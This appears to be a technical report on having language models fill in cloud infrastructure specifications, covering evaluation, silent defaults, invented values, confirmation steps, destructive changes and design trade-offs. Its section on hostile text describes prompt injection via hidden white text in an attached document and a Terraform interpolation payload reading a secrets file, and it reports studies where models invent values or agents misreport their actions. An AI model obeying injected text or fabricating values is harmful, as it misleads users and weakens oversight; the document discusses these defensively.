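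Before launch there are no real conversations to sample, but people can make some from complete requests with known answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) uses conversations made this way. A model splits a complete request into single requirements and rewrites them as successive messages from a user who gradually explains what they want. People then check that the meaning is unchanged, so the request's known answer can be used to evaluate the conversation.

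The reverse method, in which a model writes a message from a finished record, needs careful checking. *LLMStructBench* (2026) reports that emails generated from complicated records often left out crucial values. Its makers removed or corrected faulty examples until every message contained everything in the record. That suits their purpose, but a test made only of complete messages can't show whether a model invents missing values. A test for filling in specifications should also include messages with details deleted on purpose and the right answers changed to `null`.

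Labelling takes little time if the schema is small. Ferguson and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes to label a loan agreement with 13 fields, though most of these agreements run to more than 100 pages. A financial report with 369 fields took them eight hours. A short conversation with four fields should take a minute or two.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still had errors after people and a model had checked them. MultiWOZ has gone through four corrected versions, and according to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), the first fixed labels across more than 40% of the turns. A team can't confirm that a model is 99% accurate if 3% of the labels it is tested against are wrong. With 300 conversations, the team can address this by rereading every case in which the model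 and the label disagree, which will be a few dozen at most if the model is accurate. It should also recheck a sample of the cases where they agree, in case both are wrong.

### Requests with no single right answer

Extraction is harder to evaluate when a real conversation has no single right label. A colleague who types "in Europe" may want Frankfurt or Ireland, so scoring a model against either label would reward lucky guesses.

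In most such cases the right label is `null`, because the model should ask. Two people can label each conversation independently, and where they choose different regions, the testers can treat the field as open. Some fields instead need a list of acceptable answers, like the two service names. The test then also measures how a model handles ambiguity, and filling in Frankfurt counts as inventing a value. A model could avoid inventing values by always answering `null`, so the testers must also count how often it does so when the conversation makes the value clear. Otherwise they would prefer a system that asks about everything.

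This leaves some cases where people disagree about whether a request is clear. Someone who needs a service "for the customer demo on Friday" might mean `staging` or `prod`, and one labeller may think the answer is obvious while another would ask. The labellers may also share an assumption that the users don't, such as taking "Europe" to mean Frankfurt because their own team is there. The problem is worse for generated code, because the benchmark's author has to settle every unstated detail of the program, as happened with the bucket's name in Jouini's checks.

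Once the system is in use, the confirmation step provides labels from users, who know what they meant. Each time a user changes a value the model filled in, the program can save the conversation and the corrected specification as a new test case. Values that users leave unchanged are weaker evidence, because someone who clicks through without reading can confirm a wrong region. These records are therefore better for finding errors than for estimating how often they occur.

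## Which errors get through when the specification is valid?

Even a well-tested model sometimes returns a specification that passes every automatic check but is still wrong, for example because it names Frankfurt when the user wanted Ireland. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes a coding agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement at the start. All its later work fits the misreading, so the build, the tests and the code review all pass. Terraform's own checks don't catch this kind of error either. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) found that about 90% of generated configurations passed those checks at the first attempt, regardless of how well they matched the request.

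The table lists eight kinds of error that remain, each with the remedy that addresses it most directly.

| Error | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | Nobody gives a term for a system, and the software sets one year | A required field without a default |
| Invented value | The user names no region, and the model writes Frankfurt | "Not stated" as a permitted value |
| Misheard value | "Fifty days" becomes 15 | Reading the values back to the user |
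| Dropped requirement | "Only from the office network" fits no field | A list of requirements without a field |
| Outdated value | The user considers Ireland and decides against it, but the model writes Ireland | Reading the values back to the user |
| Wrong blueprint | The user needs a searchable database and gets a file store | Clarifying questions |
| Destructive change | Encrypting a database replaces it with an empty one | Review of the plan, with a policy check |
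| Hostile text | A hidden line in an attached document sets the environment to `dev` | A quotation and its source behind each value |

### How a blank parameter deleted UniSuper's private cloud

The clearest case of a silent default involved no language model. In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost its private cloud, a group of servers that Google ran for it alone. The cloud held hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

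Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023. Google's operators had set up the private cloud with an internal tool because UniSuper needed capacity in a particular place. They followed the company's procedures but left one parameter blank. The system filled it with a fixed term of one year, a default that nobody knew about. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. No warning went out because Google sends one before deletions that customers request, and nobody had requested this one. By then Google had replaced the tool with an automated process, but the one-year term still applied.

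Staff at Google and UniSuper worked around the clock for several days to restore the network, security settings, applications and data. According to a joint statement published by UniSuper (2024), the fund kept duplicates in two geographies and the deletion removed both. Google's later account describes a single region with two zones. Either way, the duplication failed because both copies belonged to the same subscription. The data survived in backups, some in Google's separate storage service and some with another provider. Google then corrected the default and checked every other private cloud of this type for the same problem.

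If the end date had been a required field with no default, the operators could not have left it blank. If some systems should have no end date, "none" has to be a value that someone chooses, separate from "not stated". Ferguson and colleagues similarly distinguish explicitly empty fields from absent ones in their scoring.

Showing users the defaults, as in the confirmation table for the todos service, helps only with defaults that are available to the program. The default in the UniSuper case came from the system behind the tool. Terraform has a similar limitation, because a plan shows "known after apply" for any value that the cloud provider will choose. For settings that can delete something, the program should therefore read the deployed system's settings and compare them with the specification.

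Some defaults are written into the model's instructions. The test prompt in *SO-Bench* tells the model to use the schema's default for any required field it can't extract, or the first value on the list if there is no default. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs complete answers. But the first environment on the todos list is `dev`. If that schema didn't allow `null`, the same instruction would make the model choose `dev` whenever the user forgot to mention production, leaving a production database without deletion protection. Merlin's 30-day fallback for logs has the same weakness.

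### Values invented because the field is required

Removing defaults pressures the model to supply something. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured this with questions that had no answer. In one test, the model had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the text of the replies was missing. The table shows how often five models made up a reaction in three answer formats.

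| Model | Free text | Required fields | Fields that accept "insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 88% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented an answer only when the form gave it no way to report that it had no evidence. An instruction not to guess made no difference as long as the fields were required. Opus usually broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't answer.

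The todos schema already permits `null`, which should work well with a model like GPT-5.5. It may do little for the small models that infra-x runs by default, since all nine open models in the test still invented answers in at least 60% of trials. Usman also ran five of them with constrained decoding that always allowed "insufficient evidence" as an output, but in 203 trials they never produced it for any of the three fields that mattered.

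The figures may overstate the problem for infrastructure, because thousands of likes give a model something to guess from, while a request that omits the region often contains no hint. The results also varied by subject. Sonnet 4.6 usually invented the mood of a crowd but always refused to describe a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. A team therefore has to test its own blueprint with requests that leave out details.

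### A quotation behind each value

The phone call test also suggests a remedy. With required fields, GPT-5.5 invented the caller's mood in all 20 trials, choosing from a list that had no honest option. It didn't invent a single quotation from the caller, because it could write in that field that none was available. A blueprint can use this by requiring the user's words next to each value:

```json
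"region": { "value": "eu-central-1", "quote": "in Europe" }
```

An ordinary program can catch made-up quotations by checking that the quoted words occur in the user's messages. Here the quotation is genuine but doesn't support choosing Frankfurt. A stricter program would accept a region only if the quotation contained its name or a listed synonym, and would otherwise ask the user. Even that program would accept Frankfurt if the quotation were "anywhere but Frankfurt".

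Quotations don't catch a misheard value. Suppose someone asks by voice to keep old versions of the quarterly reports for fifty days, and the speech recognition writes "fifteen". The model copies 15 into the specification, and the quotation matches the transcript. Both numbers are within any sensible range, so no policy check will reject 15. Only the speaker can notice the error, and only if the program shows "15 days" before the bucket starts deleting old versions.

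### Requirements that no field can hold

A small schema excludes useful settings along with harmful ones. Suppose the person requesting the todos service adds that it should be reachable only from the office network. The schema has no field for this, so the model leaves it out, and the finished service accepts requests from the whole internet even though all four rows of the confirmation table are correct.

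The blueprint can include a field for requirements that fit nowhere else, and the renderer can be set not to run until someone has dealt with every entry. This works only if the model detects that a requirement has no field. As a second check, a program can use the quotations to highlight the parts of the conversation that no value quotes, such as "only from the office network". Pandey describes a related check at Salesforce, where a table links each success criterion to the code and the test that cover it. Highlighting works best for short requests, because most of the unquoted text in a long conversation will be greetings and asides, and users will soon stop looking at it.

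### When users change their minds

Someone may choose Frankfurt, ask whether Ireland would be cheaper, and then decide to stay with Frankfurt. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks with exchanges like this. About a quarter of the tasks were function calls, where the change affected one argument. The others involved code, databases and mathematics.

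| How the model received the task | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| The same information over several messages | 55.4% |
| Several messages, with two clarifications that changed nothing | 51.0% |
| Several messages, with a change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Several messages, with a change that the user rejected | 47.4% |

A rejected change reduced accuracy more than an accepted one. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the value the user had turned down. The loss of accuracy also grew with repetition. In four models, four rejected changes reduced accuracy by 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for four rounds of clarification.

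The differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages. On the database tasks, five very different models all scored 42–43% when the information arrived over several messages, which suggests that something in the test limited their scores. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found smaller losses when users added, revised and switched requests. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on mathematics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on programming tasks.

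Since even harmless clarifications reduce accuracy, the program should handle follow-up questions without the model where it can. When a user picks Ireland from a list, the program can write `eu-west-1` into the field itself. For changes in free text, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends gathering all the requirements into one message and starting again. The specification already summarizes the requirements, so the program could send the model only the current specification and the latest message. However, an early misreading would then stay in the specification without the words that would correct it, which is another reason to store quotations.

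### Clarifying questions

A wrong blueprint is hard to catch by checking values, because a file store's name, region and size can all be right even when the user needed a database. The system has to ask what the user needs the storage for before it chooses a blueprint.

Yang and colleagues built a set of 300 deliberately vague Terraform requests to study which clarifying questions are worth asking. In one, a user complains that "our database is getting slow for users in other regions". The intended solution was a pair of database copies with traffic split between them, but a cache or a second full database would also fit the complaint. A model writes about ten possible specifications, and a program finds where they differ. The program ranks the differences by entropy, which Trooskens and colleagues use to measure determinism, so an even split ranks highest. If five of the ten candidates include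 a cache, the program asks about the cache before anything on which nine agree. It then removes every candidate that conflicts with the user's answer.

With Claude Opus 4.6 and five yes-or-no questions, the resulting design scored 64.7% for structural similarity to the intended one and 32.3% for exact resources and settings, compared with 53.2% and 26.4% when the model made up its own questions. Adding more questions helped a little. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, going from five to fifteen questions raised structural similarity from 49.0% to 54.8%.

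These low scores show how much a vague request leaves undecided when all of AWS is available. A catalogue of five blueprints with a few fields each leaves far fewer possibilities, so a handful of questions should settle much more of the request. But the users in this study were simulated by a model that could look up the right answer, and real users may not know whether they need a cache. Like voting, the method misses any mistake that all the candidates share.

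A new rule can be correct in itself and still have the wrong effect if it is in the wrong place. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in network configuration, where a device applies the first rule that matches. This is a common risk, since 69 of the 237 different access lists in a large cloud provider's network contained conflicting rules, and 48 of those had more than 20 conflicts.

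Their tool, Clarify, has GPT-4 write the new rule and a small JSON specification, which the user checks. Another program then looks for an example of network traffic that the device would treat differently depending on where the rule goes. The user sees both outcomes, such as a route being accepted in one case and rejected in the other, and picks one. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 existing ones would need at most seven questions. Mondal and colleagues call the tool a toy demonstration. It can place a new rule only at the top or bottom, and they tried it on three made-up routers, where it asked 17 questions while building 14 sets of rules.

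A system for choosing blueprints could work the same way. Anyone can answer a question like "Should colleagues be able to search inside the reports, or only download them?", but choosing between a bucket and a database requires some knowledge of AWS.

If the model asked too many questions, users would go back to the form that the conversation was meant to replace. Pandey's team at first sent nearly every open question to an engineer, including ones about which commands ran the tests. They then separated lookups, which their agent could answer from existing files, from judgements, which only a person could make. On one feature, this left one question for a human. For the todos service, the model may be able to look up the region, but a person has to decide whether Friday's demo counts as production.

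*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network operations, recommends that the system record typed answers to a small set of questions before it generates any change. The specification is a natural place to keep these answers.

### Do people notice errors when asked to confirm?

Several of these remedies end with a person reading the values and approving them. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from studies of voting machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to check. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) gave 108 people a list of candidates to vote for in a mock election. The machine showed their choices correctly on the screen but changed at least one vote on the printed ballot.

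Only 25 of the 108 looked at the printout, and 19 of those noticed a change. Of the people who received reminders, 44% looked, compared with 2% of the others. Even so, only about a third of the reminded voters would have caught the error. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which participants had to compare the ballot with their list. They made four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

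So a confirmation step should require more than a click on "Approve". For an important field such as the environment, the program can leave the row blank, have the user choose the value again, and compare that choice with the model's. Users of an infrastructure tool will probably do worse than the voters in the second experiment, though, because they have no written list to compare with and can't recognise a wrong service size if they never thought about what it should be.

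A good summary may also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent made. Twelve participants who used it to check the agent's answers found errors faster than with the usual log of the agent's steps, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. The study was small, and the agent's web searches were harder to check than four rows of values, but a tidy confirmation table could plausibly have the same effect.

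A program, not the model, should write the text that people confirm. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In a travel task, the agent's log gave 4 July as the start date while the screen showed 9 July. A program that inserts values from the specification into a fixed sentence, such as "The service will run in Frankfurt", can't introduce this kind of mismatch.

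Sometimes a user rejects the summary without saying which part is wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a way to work out which earlier interpretation to question. Suppose the user turns down the private bucket. The system had recorded two things: that the reports are files, and that nobody outside the company needs them. It now considers a database to be 70% likely and a public website 30%. The suspicion attached to interpretation $i$ is

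$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ ruled out by } i} b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants $x$. Only the first interpretation rules out the database, and only the second rules out the website, so their scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The system would first ask whether the reports are really files. It could also discard an interpretation with a very high score without asking. In tests in which a model had to guess what a user had in mind, this approach took 46–79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. It relies on a list of possible intentions, and a catalogue of blueprints provides one, except when the user wants something that isn't in it.

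### A correct specification that deletes a database

Some requests are dangerous even if the model understands them perfectly. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*, a user added the correct setting to encrypt an existing database. Terraform's AWS plug-in can't change that setting on an existing database, so Terraform planned to destroy the database and create a new one. It stopped because the user had set `prevent_destroy = true`.

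Only the plan shows this problem, because the same specification is harmless for a new database. HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* shows that Terraform marks a replacement with `-/+` and the words "will be replaced". Someone who has only asked for encryption may not realise that replacement means losing the data, so the program should translate the notice into plain words, such as "This deletes the orders database and creates an empty one."

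A policy check can block any plan that deletes a database until a specialist approves it. *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?* advises that this check is reliable only if Terraform always runs through an automated process, because otherwise someone can forget the check and apply the plan. The `prevent_destroy` setting is part of the code, but HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that it doesn't apply once someone removes the resource's configuration. If a user deletes the specification and the renderer drops the database from the code, the setting no longer protects the database.

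Rehearsing the change can reveal errors that reviewers missed in the plan. Dale (2026), in *Reviewing Infrastructure as Code Changes*, suggests building a test environment without the change and then applying the change to it, as would happen in production. The test database must contain data, or nobody will notice if the change replaces it with an empty one.

### Hostile text in a document

Users may attach documents to a request, such as a supplier's list of requirements. A language model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so whoever wrote the document can try to instruct the model, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, white text on a white page might state that all deployments use the `dev` environment. If the model follows that instruction, the specification is still valid, but the production database has no deletion protection.

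The schema limits the damage, since no text can make the model fill in a public-access field that doesn't exist. A policy check can catch a forbidden combination, such as production data outside Europe, but it won't catch a wrong `dev`, because `dev` is a permitted value. The quotation helps more if the program also records where it came from. The program can then accept the environment only from the user's own messages, or show "from supplier.pdf, page 3" beside the value. Accepting it only from the user's messages blocks legitimate values when the document contains the requirements, and users who have to approve twenty values from a file may approve the hostile one too.

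The renderer has to escape free-text fields because Terraform evaluates anything between `${` and `}` in a quoted text value as an expression. If a blueprint has a description field, a document could supply `${file("secrets.txt")}`, and Terraform would copy that file's contents into the description. Writing `$${` instead of `${` makes Terraform treat the characters as ordinary text. The todos service avoids the problem because the pattern for its name excludes these characters.

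## What can the model be allowed to do when no approved module fits?

A user might reasonably want the todos service to accept requests only from the office network, but the blueprint has no field for that. Until somebody adds one, the system can refuse the request, pass it to a specialist, or let the model decide more than usual. Several existing designs take the third option, and they differ mainly in who chooses the resources.

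| What the model does | Who chooses the resources | How the todos service could get its restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in fields | The blueprint's authors | It can't until somebody adds a field |
| Chooses and connects approved modules | The model, from a catalogue of modules | The model adds an approved module for access lists |
| Writes a typed resource graph, which a program compiles | The model, from everything the compiler supports | The model adds an access list to the graph and links it to the API |
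| Writes code that must pass checks | The model | The model writes the code for the access list |
| Acts directly on the cloud under policy | The model, one request to the provider at a time | The model creates the access list immediately |

Designs further down the table let users ask for more, but they also leave more for somebody to check afterwards. A company can use several designs at once, for example by allowing only field-filling in production but direct action in a test account.

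### Connecting approved modules

HashiCorp recommends that AI agents build systems from versioned, tested modules in a company's private registry, and "never raw resources". A policy can enforce this by rejecting code that uses anything outside the registry. HashiCorp sells both the registry and the policy checks, and it gives no measurements of how well agents do under this rule.

Suppose the company has an approved module that limits an API to certain network addresses. The model could then add this to the todos code:

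```hcl
module "office_only" {
  source  = "app.terraform.io/acme/ip-allow-list/aws"
  version = "1.0.3"

  api_arn       = module.todos_api.stage_arn
  allowed_cidrs = ["203.0.113.0/24"]
}
```

The `api_arn` line passes the API's identifier from one module to the other, and the last line gives the office's range of addresses. A registry-only rule checks where the module comes from, but not its inputs. If the model wrote `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every address on the internet, the code would still comply. A second policy could forbid that value, but putting the office's addresses inside the module and removing the input would be simpler.

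Modules can only connect through the inputs and outputs their authors provided. If the todos module doesn't output the API's identifier, the model can't attach an access list without changing the module.

Choosing modules is a separate skill from connecting them, and HashiCorp's published example of its connector for AI agents hardly tests it. In that example, the engineer's request already names the four modules to use, so the agent only has to connect them. Someone who wants "somewhere to keep the quarterly reports" doesn't know what the modules are called, so the agent would have to choose them.

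### MACOG: a typed graph and a compiler

If the registry has no module for access lists, the model has to choose individual resources. It can still avoid writing much of the code by describing the resources and their links in a graph, which a compiler turns into Terraform. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called MACOG. It has eight agents with separate roles, such as architect, engineer and reviewer, though several are mostly wrappers around ordinary tools.

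The architect agent turns the request into an intermediate representation, written as

$$P = \langle V, E, S \rangle,$$

where $V$ is the set of resources, $E$ the links between them, and $S$ the requirements for the whole system, such as a budget or a rule that data stays in the EU. For the restricted todos service, $V$ would contain the API, the program, the database table and the access list. Each resource has a kind, a provider, a region, typed fields, and obligations such as encryption for later checks to confirm. A second agent then adapts the graph to the current version of the provider's schema. The graph is well typed only if every field fits that schema and the links contain no circles, which would exclude GPT-5.4's encryption key and log that each depended on the other.

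The compiler next writes a skeleton for each resource, with its required fields and its references to other resources. For the switches on the quarterly reports bucket, the skeleton might be:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  # the model fills in the remaining fields
}
```

The engineer agent completes the skeleton under constrained decoding, with a mask built from Terraform's grammar and the provider's list of fields. The mask blocks misspelled fields but allows both `true` and `false` for a boolean field, so the model chooses a value that an approved module would have set in advance.

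A parser then translates the finished code back into a graph, and a program compares this with the graph the compiler started from, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of fields. If the access list has disappeared or is linked to the wrong API, the graphs differ and the system makes a repair. The model's task at this stage is to add values missing from the original graph, so the comparison presumably can't check them.

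Four kinds of checks follow: `terraform validate`, policy checks, a cost estimate and a trial deployment. The trial runs in LocalStack, which imitates AWS on a developer's computer, and then in a temporary cloud account. MACOG combines the results in a score,

$$J = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + w_4 x,$$

where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are 1 if the code fails the schema, policy or deployment check and 0 if it passes, $x$ is the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the budget (zero if it doesn't), and the $w$s are weights. $J$ is zero only when the code passes everything. Each failed check returns a specific finding, such as a missing field, and fixed rules translate the finding into a small edit to the code or the graph. The loop repeats until $J$ is zero or the attempts run out, in which case MACOG reports the requirements it could not meet.

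A repair can satisfy a check by changing what the user asked for. Khan and colleagues give a change of region as an example of an edit to the graph. If a type of server isn't available in Frankfurt, moving the server to Ireland could bring $J$ to zero, and no check would fail unless the graph recorded Frankfurt as a requirement.

The reported results are too doubtful to show how well any of this works. GPT-5 with MACOG reportedly scores 74.02 on the IaC-Eval benchmark, or 64.89 without constrained decoding. But in the paper's first version, submitted in October 2025, the main table's caption describes the MACOG column as "placeholder values". There is no known corrected version. The 74.02 also appears in the abstract, so the label may be left over from a draft.

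Other details are odd too. IaC-Eval has 458 tasks, and no whole number of correct answers gives 64.89%, since 297 would be 64.85% and 298 would be 65.07%. A different set of tasks or an average over several runs could explain this, but Khan and colleagues mention neither. They also don't explain how they masked the output of GPT-5, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Without MACOG, GPT-5 with a few examples in the prompt scores 12.53, below the 19.36 that Kon and colleagues reported for the much older GPT-4. If the numbers are genuine, the trial deployment matters more than the mask, because removing the trial deployment lowers the score to 56.93.

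### When the plan leaves something out

A compiler can't add a resource that the plan omits, and comparing the code with the plan won't reveal the omission. sumantthakur, whose list of faults in valid code appears earlier, traced many of those faults to resources missing from the plan. His system has a planner agent that decides which resources should exist and a second agent that writes the Terraform. A program adds dependencies it can infer from field names. For example, a resource with a `vpc_id` field needs a private network (VPC).

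That program had no information about companion resources that no field mentions. A route table, which directs network traffic, can exist without any routes, and a role can exist without any permissions. When the planner left out such resources, the second agent wrote code that followed the incomplete plan. MACOG's comparison would pass the same code, because the code matches the graph exactly.

His team therefore began reviewing the plan before generating any code. Fixing a missing route at that stage means adding one entry to a JSON list. After the code is generated, a repair step would have to write the route, connect it, put it in the right file and test everything again. He reports that the review catches most of the obvious gaps, though he gives no numbers and is building a product around the approach.

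A language model does the reviewing, and it is unclear whether fixed rules should replace it. Rules are more reliable, but they need maintenance and exceptions. For example, companies sometimes leave a route table without added routes on purpose, to keep a database cut off from the internet. A rule requiring a route would flag this safe design, and an automatic repair might connect the database to the internet. An approved module avoids this problem because the people who write it know whether the network is meant to reach the internet.

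### Code that must pass checks

The model can also write all the code itself, with the code going further only if it passes automatic checks. In Jouini's experiments, looking up documentation added 29 percentage points to GPT-4o's score and retries added the other 14, taking it from 41.4% to 84.4%. Including the text of the final checks in the prompt raised it to 93.0%.

The last figure is partly artificial because those checks include hidden requirements, but a company can legitimately show the model its own policies, and the result suggests that it should. Nekrasov and colleagues likewise raised success on their repaired benchmark from 27.1% to 62.6% by giving the model structured information about resources and how to configure them. Technical validity reached 75.3%, so about one answer in eight was valid but still wrong.

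Retries mostly fix errors when the error message makes the problem clear. GPT-4o's invalid answers fell from 27 to 8 when Jouini allowed retries, but its failures on intent rose from 9 to 14, because code that had previously failed early now reached the last check. A small Qwen model kept using nonexistent arguments even after Terraform rejected them. The error message identified the unexpected argument but didn't include the correct one. Nonexistent arguments accounted for 27 of the Qwen model's 69 remaining failures, compared with 2 of 29 for GPT-4o.

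Checks can also train a model. Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraFormer*, began with about 279,000 Terraform configurations from public projects. A language model repaired faulty ones with the help of Terraform's error messages, then wrote a matching request and a set of test rules for each. The researchers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, first trained two open models to imitate the good examples. In a second stage, the models wrote their own code and received a reward of

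$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\text{rules passed}}{\text{all rules}} & \text{if Terraform can produce a plan} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the code is only valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table compares the larger model, before and after training, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that was the strongest of the 17 tested.

| Model | IaC-Eval: plan succeeds | IaC-Eval: correct | Own test: plan succeeds | Own test: correct |
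|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, before training | 42.6% | 15.5% | 30.5% | 6.4% |
| TerraFormer 14B | 72.9% | 31.4% | 70.2% | 18.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.1% | 35.4% | 78.7% | 16.9% |

Training brought a small model's performance close to that of a far larger one, which is useful for companies that want to run a model on their own computers. But it raised the rate of working plans much more than the rate of correct ones. On the researchers' own test, only about a quarter of TerraFormer's working plans were correct. The reward may be part of the reason, because code with a working plan gets a reward of 1 even if it breaks every rule. Some of the rules may also be too strict, since a model wrote them.

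Models did much better when they edited existing code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52.0% of edits right, compared with 16.9% of configurations written from scratch. This gap may overstate the benefit of editing, since the original code could already satisfy some of the rules, but it suggests that the model should start from the nearest existing module when none fits the request.

### Languages in which some mistakes don't compile

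Another option is to give the model a small language made for the task. InfoQ's *Your Next DSL Author Is a Language Model* recommends building such a language inside a mainstream typed one, where the existing compiler can check the model's work. In TypeScript, for example, a company could define a type for approved networks:

```typescript
allowAccess(todosApi, officeNetwork);  // compiles
allowAccess(todosApi, "0.0.0.0/0");    // error: not an approved network
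```

The model can combine services in ways nobody anticipated, but it can't open a service to the whole internet. That protection comes from the company's own types, not from TypeScript itself. Amazon's own kit for defining infrastructure in ordinary programming languages has to allow almost everything AWS allows, and models still did poorly with it in SWE-InfraBench.

Such languages also produce better error messages. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, an article on Martin Fowler's site, notes that their errors use the terms of the field, such as "you cannot select an action before choosing a client". A model can act on a message like this more easily than on a failure deep inside generated code.

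However, models have seen few examples of a company's private language. In *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours*, Steyert-Woods (2026) describes the same problem with the configuration files of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. Agents write plausible files with misspelled parameters, and the errors appear minutes later, when the run fails. He therefore set Claude up to receive the compiler's interpretation of its file after every change. Somebody still has to write and maintain the company's types, so this approach reduces the work a module library requires but doesn't eliminate it.

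### Acting directly on the cloud

Spacelift, which sells software for managing infrastructure, removes the code altogether in a product called Intent. The user describes what they need, and the model creates it through the cloud provider's programming interface. Spacelift says every action passes through a policy engine that can refuse it or hold it for approval. The company recommends Intent for prototypes, tests and other noncritical work, but still recommends code for important systems. Intent can't yet use a company's existing modules.

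Unlike with the encrypted database, there is also no Terraform plan to show a deletion in advance, so a policy has to catch a dangerous request when it arrives. Spacelift logs every action, and a user can tell Intent to undo one, but that won't bring back deleted data. Spacelift also offers a free version that runs on a laptop, but lists the policy engine only as a feature of the commercial version.

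Agents can conflict even when policy permits each of their actions, and the outcome can depend on timing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, give an example in which one agent is trying to permanently delete a virtual machine while another is trying to delete and rebuild it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's attempt fails because the machine is gone. The second agent then rebuilds it, and the first tries again and deletes the new machine. If the first agent deletes the machine first, the second rebuilds a machine that was supposed to stay deleted.

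Li and colleagues are building a system called CloudWeaver to prevent this. It records what each agent is trying to do and locks the affected resources before passing a request to the provider, so one agent can't delete a network while another is creating a server in it. They have tested it on a workload for Microsoft's cloud, and the results are preliminary. Writing code doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Terraform coordinates only the changes within one configuration, and two teams may have separate configurations that affect the same resource.

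### Will better models make the restrictions unnecessary?

People who favour fewer restrictions can point to falling error rates. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o on Jouini's tasks, and newer models probably do better still. Invented arguments, one of the main things a renderer prevents, are much rarer in the stronger models. The module library also needs maintenance, and users have to wait whenever it lacks what they need.

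The trade-off depends on a few quantities. Suppose the library covers a share $c$ of requests. A model writing code directly makes a damaging error with probability $p$, filling in a specification reduces this to $q$, and an error costs $d$ on average. If upkeep costs $u$ per request and each request outside the library costs an extra $e$ in specialists' time, the library saves money when

$$c\,(p - q)\,d > u + (1 - c)\,e.$$

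If $c = 0.8$, $p = 5\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $d = \$5{,}000$, the library prevents \$160 of damage per request. If $u$ is \$40 and $e$ is \$400, the library costs \$120 and is worth having. If a better model lowers $p$ to 2%, the benefit falls to \$40 and the library loses money. These numbers are invented, but if costs stay fixed, the library no longer pays for itself on these terms once $p$ is low enough. AI may also lower $u$ and $e$ by helping specialists write and update modules, so better models won't necessarily make the library less worthwhile.

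Steyert-Woods describes a real case of removing such a layer. His company had used a few thousand lines of TypeScript to generate its configuration. In October 2026, Claude replaced this with plain configuration files in one pass, deleting more than 5,000 lines, and the result worked on its first run. This is one success reported by someone at the company that makes the product, and a failed test run does far less damage than a deleted database. He also kept the compiler's feedback, which he considers the reason the change succeeded.

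Defenders of the restrictions answer that audit, reproducibility and limited authority don't depend on the model's skill. They are right, but these arguments don't all support the same restrictions.

The strongest of them is limited authority. A company doesn't give every engineer permission to delete every database, however good the engineers are, and the same caution makes sense for a model that may receive a mistaken or hostile instruction. HashiCorp recommends giving each agent its own identity, limited to one project, and credentials that expire after each run, and letting it propose changes but not approve them. HashiCorp also warns that an agent's own tests can't replace independent checks, because an agent can confidently reason its way to a wrong change. Li and colleagues point out that even a more capable agent can't allow for another agent's plans without information about them.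 But a company can impose all these limits on a model that is free to write any code, so they don't by themselves require approved modules.

Reproducibility is a good reason to keep code but a weaker reason to use a renderer, because people can save a Terraform file that a model wrote and apply it again like any other file. On the next request, however, a model may produce a new design for the same need, as with Teplitsky's landing zones. This is a problem for a company that builds 200 similar systems, which need to be alike so that one correction can fix them all. A company that builds one unusual system has little to gain from a renderer.

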